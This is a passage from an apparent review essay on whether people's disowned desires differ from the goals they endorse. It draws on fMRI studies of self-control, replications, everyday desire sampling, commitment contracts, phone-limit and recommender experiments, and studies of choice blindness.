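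Kable and Glimcher also came to doubt the pattern of choices that the two systems were supposed to explain. *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity* (Glimcher, Kable and Louie) reports that the choices of 10 people, who each faced several hundred pairs of options, differed significantly from what "inner conflict" models predict. *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making* (Kable and Glimcher, 2010) proposes that people discount later rewards from the time of the soonest one on offer, not from the present.

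Suppose the impatient person, with a *k* of 0.05, chooses between $20 today and $40 in 30 days. The later payment is worth $16 to her now, so she takes the $20. Now suppose both payments are delayed by 60 days. If she discounts from today, the $20 is worth $5 and the $40 about $7.30, so she switches to the larger payment. If she discounts from the date of the earlier payment, the values are still $20 and $16, so she doesn't switch. A two-system theorist would expect her to become more patient, because neither payment is immediate enough to excite the impatient system.

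### How weights change a choice

The single-process view extends easily to options that differ in more than time and money. The value of an option is a weighted sum of its attributes:

value = *w*₁ × *a*₁ + *w*₂ × *a*₂ + …

Each *a* is the option's score on one attribute, and each *w* is how much that attribute counts for this person at this moment. Suppose Mara's two options differ in how much fun they are tonight and how good she will feel tomorrow, both scored out of 10.

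| | Fun tonight | Tomorrow | Value with weights 0.60 and 0.40 | Value with weights 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | 8 | 2 | 5.60 | 5.30 |
| Reading | 5 | 6 | 5.40 | 5.45 |

Moving only 0.05 of the weight from tonight to tomorrow makes Mara put down the phone, with no change in her tastes and no second system involved. Scholz and colleagues note that such weights can shift with a person's attention and with how someone presents the options, so she might scroll on Monday and read on Tuesday for trivial reasons.

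The weights describe what moves Mara, which may differ from what she thinks should move her. She might say on reflection that tomorrow should count as much as tonight. A disowned desire would then be one that gets more weight than the person thinks it should. The model is compatible with this idea, but its equation has no term for how much weight she thinks a desire should get, so researchers can fit the weights perfectly and still not know which of them she would change.

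### Dieters choosing snacks

Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, applied this idea to dieters. The vmPFC, or ventromedial prefrontal cortex, is the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Dieters in a scanner rated 50 foods for taste and then for health, or the other way round. For each person, the researchers picked a food that the person had rated as neutral on both, and the person then chose between it and each of the others. Afterwards, everyone had to eat their choice from one randomly selected trial.

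The researchers compared 19 people who had mostly exercised self-control with 18 who had not. The self-controllers chose food based on both health and taste, while the others went by taste alone. In both groups, vmPFC activity rose with how much the person wanted the food. This activity reflected both health and taste in the self-controllers, but only taste in the others.

This is weaker evidence for a single value signal than it might appear, because the researchers grouped people by their choices. If vmPFC activity follows what people choose, it should reflect health more in people who choose healthy food, wherever their concern for health comes from.

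Hare, Camerer and Rangel kept one idea from the two-system view. An area in the left frontal lobe, which they identified as part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, was more active when people resisted a tasty but unhealthy food than when they gave in. Its activity did not follow the health ratings, so it did not seem to contain a separate value signal. The researchers proposed that it instead changes how much health counts in the vmPFC. They speculated that the vmPFC evolved to predict short-term value and that humans later became able to include longer-term concerns.

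If this account is right, there is one set of values and a separate process that can adjust their weights. That gives the division claim some support, because long-term goals would need special help from another part of the brain. But the lateral area would adjust a person's wants without supplying rival ones, so the account does not fully support Watson's view.

### What happened when another team repeated it

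By 2022 the dieting study had more than 2,000 citations, but nobody had directly replicated it. Scholz and colleagues did so with 80 people in the Netherlands, testing the same four predictions under a plan they had registered in advance.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| vmPFC activity follows how much people want a food | Supported |
| It reflects health in self-controllers but not in others | Supported, with reservations |
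| The lateral area is more active when self-control succeeds | Not supported |
| Activity in the two areas is linked during self-control | Mixed |

The reservations about the second prediction are serious. Health ratings were related to vmPFC activity in the self-controllers and not in the others, but a direct comparison of the groups, which the original study had not reported, showed that the difference could have been due to chance (*p* = .093). The relationship in self-controllers was also no longer statistically significant when Scholz and colleagues averaged activity across the whole vmPFC instead of using one selected point per person. Taste, which should have mattered to everyone, was not significantly related to vmPFC activity in the self-controllers.

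The third prediction failed. In a whole-brain analysis, the researchers found no sign that the lateral area was more active in self-controllers when they resisted. They then followed the original method more closely, picking for each person the single point in the lateral area that showed the biggest difference between success and failure. The original result reappeared, but it disappeared again when they averaged over the whole lateral area. Picking single points also produced the effect in white matter, the brain's wiring, where they expected no such difference, so the method seems able to produce the result almost anywhere.

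For the fourth prediction, the researchers did not find the link originally reported among the self-controllers. Among the 59 people who had shown any self-control, activity in the lateral area was negatively related to activity in one part of the vmPFC, as predicted, but positively related to activity in another area nearby.

The replication may have had too few successful dieters to challenge the 2009 study. Only 6 of the 80 participants met the original definition of a self-controller, so Scholz and colleagues relaxed it and got 15. All 80 said they were dieting to lose weight or keep it steady, but only 6 had recently lost weight or kept off weight they had lost earlier. Many may not have cared much about their diet, an explanation that Scholz and colleagues accept they can't rule out. Neither study measured whether people wished they didn't want the chocolate.

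Still, the study's finding that a signal in the vmPFC tracks how much people want something, which both camps could accept, has held up best, while its claim that a special mechanism supports long-term goals has held up worst. Scholz and colleagues suggest that people who succeed at self-control may simply find tempting food less valuable from the start.

### Eighty studies of waiting for money

Lakhani and colleagues tested the two-system view more broadly by pooling 80 fMRI studies of delay discounting, with 3,235 participants, including some with psychiatric diagnoses. If impulsive and patient choices come from different systems, value areas should be more active when people take the earlier reward, and control areas should be more active when they wait.

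The method counts how many studies reported a peak of activity within 10 millimetres of each point in the brain. The table lists the areas where these peaks clustered and the highest share of studies that reported a peak near any one point.

| What researchers compared | Studies | Main areas | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher and lower subjective value | 24 | Striatum, vmPFC, posterior cingulate | 62.5% |
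| Immediate reward on offer or not | 9 | Left vmPFC | 44.4% |
| Doing the task and resting or doing a control task | 29 | Upper medial frontal, lateral frontal, insula | 51.7% |
| Hard and easy choices | 18 | Upper medial frontal, insula | 50.0% |
| Taking the earlier reward and waiting | 14 | Small upper medial frontal area | 28.6% |
| Waiting and taking the earlier reward | 24 | Movement and visual areas | 37.5% |

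The last two rows count against the two-system view. Taking the earlier reward was not reliably associated with activity in the value areas, nor was waiting with activity in the control areas. The strongest result for waiting was in the part of the brain that controls movement. Lakhani and colleagues found that most of the studies behind this result had told participants to choose the later reward with the right middle finger and the earlier one with the index finger.

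The method also leaves out studies that found nothing, which makes weak effects look stronger. Lakhani and colleagues came across 20 studies that had looked for areas more active when people took the earlier reward and found none. They came across 15 such studies for waiting and only two for subjective value.

Kable is one of the four authors, and the conclusion supports a view he has long held. But the team registered the analysis in advance and got similar results with a different pooling method and without the clinical groups. An earlier meta-analysis did find activity in the areas that the two-system view predicts for patient choices, but it included only seven studies of such choices.

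McClure's basic observation partly holds, since offering an immediate reward did go with activity in the left vmPFC. But the same area responds to subjective value, so the single-process explanation also covers this result. The evidence also supports a separate role for the control areas, which become active when people are working on a choice, especially a hard one, whichever option they take. Value and control areas therefore seem to play different roles in choosing, but this does not mean that the brain has two sets of desires.

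### Patterns, brain damage and stimulation

Counting peaks of activity could miss a difference spread thinly over the brain. Ye and Wang (2023), in *Multivariate analysis differentiates intertemporal choices in both value and cognitive control network*, trained a computer to recognise whole patterns of brain activity in 142 people. It could tell whether activity came from choices to wait or choices to take $20 today with 76 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The points in the brain that helped most to distinguish the choices lay in both the value and the control areas. The lateral frontal points helped even though they were not more active overall for either choice.

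So brain activity does differ between the two kinds of choice, in ways that a count of peaks can miss, but this need not mean that the choices have different sources. The immediate payment was always $20, while the later one ranged from $21 to $58. People presumably waited more often when the later offer was good, so the computer may have picked up how attractive the offer was. The points in the ventral striatum that helped the computer most were also more active when people waited, the opposite of what one would expect if that region produced impatience.

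Studies of brain damage give stronger evidence about causes. If the vmPFC belonged to an impatient system, damage to it should make people more patient. Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues (2021), in *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*, compared 12 patients with such damage to 41 healthy people. The healthy people were more willing to wait for large sums than for small ones. The patients showed no such difference, and they were less patient than the healthy group when the sums were large. Most earlier studies had also found that such patients are impatient. These results fit the idea that the vmPFC helps people value rewards in general, including distant ones.

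The patients became more willing to wait for the money when the researchers asked them to imagine something they might be doing when it arrived. Other areas can apparently make up for some of the damage, which suggests that the brain doesn't keep a single list of values in the vmPFC.

Stimulation provides better evidence than the dieting replication that the lateral frontal area matters for self-control. Hare, Hakimi and Rangel (2014), in *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC are associated with temporal discounting*, cite an experiment in which magnetic pulses temporarily reduced activity there and made people choose more impatiently. In their own study of 27 people, the area was more active when people chose to wait, even after the researchers accounted for how much each offer was worth to the person. The researchers had found earlier that people who weren't dieting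 chose more like successful dieters after a reminder to consider health. The lateral area may therefore matter for patience even if Hare, Camerer and Rangel were wrong about how.

The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) may also contain value signals of its own, contrary to the 2009 study. In *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects*, Wilson, HajiHosseini and Hutcherson (2021) told 50 hungry people to focus on health, reduce their cravings or respond naturally while deciding what to eat. When people followed the instructions, value-related activity in the dlPFC changed in line with the goal. The more people relied on this area, the less their liking for the foods had changed when they rated them again after the scan. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the dlPFC helps people act on a goal for the moment without changing what they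 like.

Of the results here, this one probably looks most like an endorsed goal temporarily overruling an urge. But the researchers assigned the goals, so participants may not have endorsed them. A participant who thought diets were silly would still have had to focus on health when told to.

### Why location cannot show that a desire is disowned

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers decided which option counted as impulsive. They recorded what people chose and how much they wanted it, and sometimes how healthy or tasty they thought it was. They rarely asked which desire people would rather be without. Treating the patient option as the endorsed one is reasonable for many dieters, but it can easily be wrong. Someone who takes $20 today because the rent is due may fully endorse that choice. Someone who wishes she could spend money but can't bring herself to do it has a patient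 desire she would rather not have. Lakhani and colleagues point out that discounting the future too little can also be harmful and that researchers have linked it to anorexia.

Finding two separate systems wouldn't settle whether urges are less our own than endorsed goals, either. Different parts of the brain handle sight and hearing, but nobody concludes that what we hear is less our own. To connect a brain area with disowned desires, researchers would have to show that it responds to people's rejection of a desire and not just to something that often goes with rejection, such as immediacy, strong craving or a difficult choice. Difficulty is a particular problem because people presumably find it hard to choose when they want something they wish they didn't want, and the control areas respond to hard choices of every kind.

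The single-process view has a similar limit. Kable and Glimcher describe the value areas as a "final common pathway" through which values guide choice, but Mara's urge and her considered judgement might begin in different parts of the brain before they reach that pathway. The evidence counts against separate systems that each promote a different option at the moment of choice, but Watson could still be right about where desires come from.

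A shared value signal isn't evidence against Frankfurt's view either, since his willing and unwilling addicts might have identical activity in the striatum. An extrapolation model could not use the strength of that signal to decide which addict's desire to carry forward. A reward can even attract people who no longer enjoy it, so a strong pull isn't good evidence of pleasure, let alone approval.

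### An experiment that would test it

A better experiment would separate endorsement from timing, which most of the existing ones run together. Participants would list several dozen of their own desires and, for each, say on two different days whether they would rather not have it. The researchers would then pick desires of four kinds, such as these:

| | Pays off soon | Pays off later |
|---|---|---|
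| Accepted | A nap after lunch | Saving for a house |
| Disowned | Scrolling in bed | Working every weekend for a promotion |

The researchers would measure the strength of each desire from choices, such as how much a person would have to be paid not to act on it for a week. They would match accepted and disowned desires on strength and decision time, then scan the participants while they made real choices about each.

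If disowned desires have their own source, they should produce a different pattern of activity from accepted desires of the same strength, in both columns of the table. A computer trained to spot disowned desires for food should also spot disowned desires for phones or work. If the pattern differs only between the columns, the researchers have found a difference in timing, like the one McClure's team was looking for. Or disowning a desire might simply lower its value signal, in which case Mara's disapproval would be one more item in the weighted sum. If no difference appeared, the single-process view would look more plausible, although fMRI might be too coarse to detect a difference.

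Scanning alone can't show what causes what, so the researchers should also use magnetic stimulation. If reducing activity in one area made people give in more often to desires they disown, but not to equally strong desires they accept, and left their opinions of both unchanged, that would be good evidence that the area helps people act on their endorsements. The case for separate sources would be much stronger if stimulating a different area changed what people endorse but not how strongly they are drawn to things.

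The dieting replication also suggests some precautions. The researchers should recruit enough people who really disown some of their desires, decide in advance which brain areas to examine, and average over each area instead of searching it for the most favourable point. They should also run the same analysis on white matter and disbelieve the effect if it appears there too.

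## Whether people act to bring their desires into line with what they endorse

If Mara's approval of reading has any authority over her urge to scroll, she should sometimes resist the urge, put her phone out of reach, pay for software that locks it, or try to make herself care less about it. Psychologists and economists have studied people doing all of this. The evidence is hard to interpret because people also resist desires they are happy to have, and some pay for restrictions they have no obvious reason to want.

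### A week of ordinary desires

Most experiments on self-control start with a temptation chosen by the researchers, but Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, asked people what they wanted. For a week, 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, most of them students, carried a device that beeped seven times a day. If they wanted something at that moment, or had in the previous half hour, they rated how strong the desire was and said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. They then rated how much it conflicted with their personal goals.

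They reported 7,827 desires, nearly half of them for food, sleep or drink.

| Conflict with a personal goal | Share of desires |
|---|---|
| None | 53.2% |
| Mild | 14.7% |
| Some | 12.4% |
| Quite a lot | 10.9% |
| High | 8.8% |

More than half of these desires probably belong to neither class in the division claim. If someone wants a coffee and has no reason to go without it, she hasn't disowned the desire, but she hasn't reflected on it and endorsed it either. The number of other desires falls steadily as conflict rises. If people disowned a distinct set of desires, one might expect a second cluster near the top of the conflict scale, but there isn't one.

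Using conflict as the measure also overstates how often people disown their desires. Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, broke desires down by type. The desire to sleep had an average conflict of 1.69 on a scale from 0 to 4, twice the figure for eating (0.84), and people tried to resist it 61 per cent of the time. Few of them can have wished to be rid of the desire for sleep, and they presumably resisted it because they had to stay awake for something, such as a lecture.

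Overall, people tried to resist 42 per cent of their desires. They acted on 17 per cent of the desires they resisted and 70 per cent of the ones they didn't.

This is better evidence that endorsement guides behaviour than the link between autonomous motives and effort, because Hofmann and colleagues also measured how strong each desire was. People acted less often on desires that conflicted with their goals, and this was not because those desires were weaker, since strength and conflict were unrelated. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether people had tried to resist, which suggests that a conflicting goal makes little difference unless it leads people to try to resist the desire.

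However, participants rated the conflict last, after saying whether they had resisted and whether they had given in. Someone who has just reported resisting a desire may infer that it conflicted with something. Whether resistance succeeded also depended on circumstances. When people were very drunk, they acted on 55 per cent of the desires they resisted, not much less than the 66 per cent of those they did not resist. They gave in to resisted desires less often in company (18 per cent) than alone (26 per cent), as one would expect if they were partly protecting their reputations.

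### People who seldom need to resist

In the Würzburg study, people who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported weaker desires and less conflict than low scorers. They also tried to resist fewer of their desires, even at the same level of conflict (35 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for low scorers), and their attempts were no more successful.

Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, reanalysed four similar datasets, covering 559 people, to find out what high scorers do instead. High scorers again had weaker conflicts. They acted on conflicting desires about as much as low scorers did (a slope of −0.03, with a margin of error that included zero), but they acted more on desires that conflicted with nothing (0.24). Wenzel and colleagues call this pattern strategic indulgence. If Mara were like this, she would scroll happily on a free Sunday and seldom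 have to decide whether to scroll on weeknights.

The evidence for strategic indulgence is mixed. Its link with self-control was .32 in the two datasets the team had already explored, but only .11 in the two it had set aside for checking the result, where it could be due to chance. Average conflict also ranged from 14 per cent of the maximum in one dataset to 47 per cent in another, so the proportion of conflict-free desires in Würzburg may not hold elsewhere.

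People can have few conflicts for different reasons. One person has arranged her life around the goals she endorses, while another never wanted much that her goals forbid, or gave up the goals that got in the way. Only the first has used the goals she endorses to govern her desires. Wenzel and colleagues can't tell these people apart, because they measured how much conflict people felt and not what they had done to avoid it. The researchers accept that high scorers may care more about meaning and productivity than about pleasure.

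In their data, people felt better at moments when they acted on a desire, even one that conflicted strongly with a goal, although the link was weaker than for desires with little conflict (.08 against .12). This result is awkward for the view that conflicting desires are bad for us.

### Paying to avoid temptation

Resisting takes effort, so a person who disowns a desire might prefer never to face it. In 2001 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled this by giving each option two values. The first, *u*, is what the option is worth to someone when nothing else is on offer, and the second, *v*, is how tempting it is. The value of a menu of options is

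V(menu) = highest (*u* + *v*) − highest *v*

The person picks the option with the highest *u* + *v*, and the value they get is that sum minus the *v* of the most tempting option on the menu. Suppose that for Mara, reading has a *u* of 10 and a *v* of 2, and scrolling has a *u* of 4 and a *v* of 7.

| Menu | Highest *u* + *v* | Highest *v* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book only | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Book and phone | 12 | 7 | 5 |
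| Phone only | 11 | 7 | 4 |

When Mara has both her book and her phone, she reads, because reading scores 12 and scrolling scores 11. But having to resist the phone halves the value of her evening, so she would pay to have it locked away even though she expects not to use it. If the temptation of scrolling rose to 9, she would scroll, and having the book would add nothing to the value of her evening.

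In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) looked for people like Mara among 120 participants at New York University. They watched a changing number on a screen, typically for 45 minutes, and could earn $2 for each of five correct answers. The temptation was a strange true story written by another participant, which they could read if they gave up the payment for one answer. Beforehand, they ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and deciding during the task. A random draw then made most of them decide during the task, whatever their ranking, so Toussaert could see what people did when they had ranked no access first but didn't get it.

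The most common ranking, at 36 per cent, was Mara's, with no access first and guaranteed access last. When Toussaert counted only preferences that people were willing to give up money or work extra minutes for, the share fell to 23 per cent. Of the 27 people with this ranking who had to face the choice anyway, only one read the story. Only 2.5 per cent gave the ranking expected of someone who was sure of giving in.

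So some people want to be free of a temptation that they expect to resist, which is close to a second-order desire. But about a third of participants preferred to keep the choice open, and few people disown their curiosity about a stranger's story. The 43 people with Mara's ranking would also pay only 14 cents on average to have no access to the story rather than keep the choice. Toussaert cites an earlier experiment in which 59 per cent of people wanted a restriction when it was free, but almost nobody would pay 25 cents for it.

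People may also commit themselves in advance for reasons that have little to do with urges they disown. In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants could commit in advance to a larger reward that required effort or waiting. An attempt to raise their own motivation explained their decisions better than a fear that their willpower would fail. Someone who enters a race to give herself a reason to train need not disown her desire to stay on the sofa.

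### Limits on phones

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied a problem much like Mara's. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily limits on other apps. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A change to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit immediately.

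Of the people who could set limits, 78 per cent voluntarily set ones that restricted their use, and they kept using them into the final weeks. Among everyone with the limit-setting tool, time on the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Participants would give up $4.20 on average to have the tool for three weeks. The tool had a larger effect on people who had said beforehand that they wanted to cut down.

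These results are hard to explain by a passing mood. Because of the delay, a person who wanted to keep scrolling at ten in the evening could not raise the limit and continue immediately. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) also report in *Digital addiction* that the effect was still stable in weeks 13 to 15.

Still, the limits don't match people's stated wishes very well. About 42 per cent of participants had said they did not want to change how much they used their phones. If people with the tool were typical, at least a fifth of them set limits that restricted them, though they had not said they wanted to cut down. Some may have wanted to use one app less and another more. But the surveys also guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and Allcott and colleagues think the tool would have had less effect without this guidance.

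Using a model of how habits form, the same economists estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. They define a self-control problem as consuming more than one would have chosen in advance, so the estimate measures the scrolling that people disown only if the earlier choice has authority over the later one. A defender of the division claim needs to argue that it does. Mara's plan at breakfast may be wiser than her choice at ten o'clock, but she may also have made it without knowing how tired she would be.

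### Contracts to exercise more, and less

People may also accept a restriction because it sounds sensible, or because they think the researchers want them to. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested for this with 1,248 members of an American gym. Each person chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The unconditional offer always pays at least as much, so the only good reason to refuse it is to push oneself to go. Even so, 64 per cent chose the conditional offer when the target was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12, and 32 per cent when it was 16.

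The researchers then offered people $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted these contracts too. About half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less. It is hard to think of a goal that would lead someone to sign both. Carrera and colleagues suggest that many people sign because they misjudge what such offers are worth. According to a separate measure, people who took the contracts were also no more aware of having a self-control problem than those who didn't.

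That separate measure better supports the idea that people want help to do what they endorse. Suppose a member expects to visit eight times, and the gym offers to add a dollar to her reward for each visit. If she has no wish to change her behaviour, the offer is worth about $8 to her. If she would pay $10 for it, and it would get her to go once more, she values the extra visit at roughly $2. On average, participants valued each extra visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3.00.

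Carrera and colleagues also told some members how often they had been to the gym and warned them that members tended to overestimate their future visits. The warning increased how much people valued being pushed to go, but made them less willing to sign contracts to go more. Some had apparently signed because they overestimated their chances of meeting the target. In *When Commitment Fails*, low-income savers chose their own savings plan and the penalty for missing it. Fifty-five per cent defaulted and lost money. People can sincerely want help keeping to a goal and still choose commitments that don't work for them.

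Allcott and colleagues reply that these problems are less likely to affect their own results. Their participants kept resetting limits over 12 weeks, whereas the gym members made one decision about an unfamiliar contract. People who used the limits also tended to show other signs of wanting to change. And when Allcott's team valued the wish to change in much the same way as Carrera's team, they found even larger self-control problems. These replies are good, and the gym contracts don't justify dismissing the phone results, but a single decision to accept a limit is weak evidence of what any one person disowns.

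### What people click and what they say they want

Recommendation algorithms mostly go by what people click on, share or linger over. If people often click on things they would rather not want, an algorithm based on their stated ideals should serve them better.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested this with news articles. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to read it, and trained a separate algorithm to predict each answer. Then they gave 6,488 new participants either a recommendation from one of the algorithms or a random article. The "ideal" algorithm tended to suggest personal finance tips, and the "actual" one a paternity scandal. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two algorithms made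 different recommendations. All of them had to read the article, whether or not they had chosen it.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
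| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People can evidently tell what they want from what they would like to want, and the difference is large enough for an algorithm to learn. It is less clear that their ideals have authority. They were less likely to choose the ideal article. They did say that it left them better off, but someone who thinks she ought to read about pensions will probably also think that doing so did her good. The last two rows are better evidence because they concern what people would do next, but the differences are small and nobody had to pay.

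*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm picked for each of 806 users with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Users rated all the tweets without knowing which were which. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and users did not prefer the political tweets it had picked. Engagement is therefore a poor guide even to what people say they want a moment later.

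The researchers also built a third feed from the tweets that each user said they wanted. This feed contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have favoured tweets that users already agreed with. An extrapolation model that replaced clicks with stated wishes might therefore exchange one bias for another. Quickly rating a tweet also differs from the cool reflection that Watson had in mind.

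### Changing the desire itself

A limit leaves the urge in place, but someone who disowns an urge might also try to weaken it. The phone experiment suggests that this is possible. For three weeks, Allcott and colleagues paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of the six apps, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. They also reported less trouble putting their phones down. Because the payments started the change, the result shows that people can weaken a habit by acting against it, but it doesn't show that they will do so because they disown it.

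Trials of deliberate personality change come closer, because people choose what to change. In 2021 Mirjam Stieger and colleagues published a trial of a three-month smartphone programme with 1,523 people who wanted to change a personality trait. Many wanted to be more conscientious, more outgoing or less anxious. People who had started the programme reported more change in the direction they wanted than people still on the waiting list. Friends and relatives noticed a change in those who wanted more of a trait, but not in those who wanted less of one. Wanting to change is probably not enough. In a 2019 study by Nathan Hudson and colleagues, students who completed more weekly challenges changed more, but accepting challenges without completing them did not help.

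A trait is broader than a desire, but becoming more outgoing partly means coming to want company more. These trials are therefore some of the best evidence that people can act on a wish to have different wants. They can't show where that wish came from, and because the most popular changes are ones that other people admire, participants may have been pursuing approval. The reports from friends make it less likely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, although some friends may have known what change to look for.

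### Telling authority from mood and politeness

A better test would let people restrict desires they accept as well as ones they disown. Suppose researchers ask Mara on several days, at different hours, which of her desires she would rather not have. Weeks later, a company with no visible connection to the researchers offers her two locks at the same price, one for her social media apps and one for her e-reader. If she buys both, she is probably easily persuaded. If she buys neither, she may not be serious when she complains about scrolling.

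Buying only the first lock would be more interesting, especially if she was as strongly drawn to her novels as to her phone. To rule out a passing mood, the researchers could make her confirm the purchase a few days later and see whether she renews it after a good week and after a bad one. To measure participants' wish to please, the researchers could run a separate study in which they tell half the participants that they expect people to want the locks, and tell the other half that they expect people not to. If the first half wanted the locks more, the wish to please would explain part of the demand.

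The researchers should also check whether Mara starts scrolling on her laptop instead. If she does, the lock has changed which device she uses, but the urge still controls her behavior. If she doesn't, and keeps paying to renew the lock with her own money when nobody is watching, her endorsement is affecting her behavior in a way that neither mood nor politeness explains, even if she later wishes she had been less strict.

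## Whether endorsed goals stay the same under reflection and over time

Suppose Mara locks her phone for a month because she would rather read. Whether the lock gives her what she really wants depends partly on whether she would still prefer reading after more thought, or in ten years. Anyone who builds an extrapolation model has to assume that the goals people endorse stay the same or change predictably.

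In an invented example, Mara rates which kind of evening she endorses, from 0 (scrolling) to 10 (reading), before and after each of four discussions. If she keeps reflecting, her view could settle on the same verdict whichever arguments she hears first. It could keep changing for as long as she thinks about it. Or she could reach a firm verdict that depends on the order in which she heard the arguments.

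| | Argument she hears first | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | For reading | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| | For scrolling | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Drifting | For reading | 5 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| | For scrolling | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Depending on order | For reading | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| | For scrolling | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A researcher who saw only the fifth row would think that Mara had settled.

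### When a choice breaks a principle

Some of the best evidence for settling comes from *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), a study of what people do when they find that they have contradicted themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six principles of rational choice. One was transitivity: someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C. For each principle, participants could either have a choice made for them according to it or make that choice themselves. The choice could determine their pay, so they had a reason to adopt only principles they agreed with. On average, about 85 per cent adopted each principle, while only about 10 per cent adopted its deliberately absurd opposite, such as picking C over A.

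Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had selected to lead people to break the principles. For example, someone might prefer a 20 per cent chance of $10 to a 40 per cent chance of $6 when a third, plainly worse lottery is available, then switch when that third lottery is removed. People who had adopted a principle broke it about as often as people who had not (30 and 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance).

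Finally, the researchers showed participants each contradiction and let them change their choices, drop the principle, do both or leave everything alone.

| Principle | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped principle | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an unchosen option makes no difference | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Choose the same way every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
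| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Changing a part that both lotteries share makes no difference | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Mixing both lotteries with a third makes no difference | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better odds of beating any given sum | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

When people resolved a contradiction in one direction or the other, they favoured the principle 79 per cent of the time. But they left more than a third of the contradictions unresolved. Tiredness may partly explain this. In a version where choosing for oneself cost $1, people left 33 per cent of contradictions unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last.

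The absurd principles help test whether people side with any rule an experimenter shows them. The few people who had adopted one sided with it in only 36 per cent of the contradictions they resolved. The reassuring difference between the absurd principles and the others disappeared when Nielsen and Rehbeck tested 500 people online with the principle about mixing lotteries. People changed their choices to fit that principle in 31 per cent of violations and dropped it in 24 per cent, compared with 31 and 22 per cent for its absurd opposite.

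The online participants also took a test of whether they check answers that seem obvious but are wrong. Among low scorers, 36 per cent changed their choices to fit the principle and 17 per cent dropped the principle. High scorers were about as likely to drop the principle (30 per cent) as to change their choices (27 per cent). If careful thought led people to the principle, we would expect high scorers to favour it more than low scorers did.

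Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a replication with 451 people that focused on the principle about removing an unchosen option. They agree that people want to follow all these principles, but found evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of them, transitivity and the one about removing an unchosen option. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more demanding principles even when someone points them out. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) remarks that experiments of this kind involve some "education" or "preaching", so participants may be learning what to endorse.

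These results suggest that people's views can settle when a principle is simple and they can easily see when they break it, as they could with a rule like "no phone after ten." But changing a lottery choice takes one click and no willpower, whereas Mara would still feel the urge to scroll after agreeing that scrolling breaks her rule. The researchers also did not ask people again a month later.

### Defending an answer one never gave

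Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants a true record of their own answers, whereas Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues have misled people about what they chose. In their first experiment, published in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Participants detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps, including those they mentioned only afterwards. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

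In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found much the same with moral opinions as with people's taste in faces. They gave 160 people a paper survey, secretly reversed two of each person's answers, then asked them to explain their views. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

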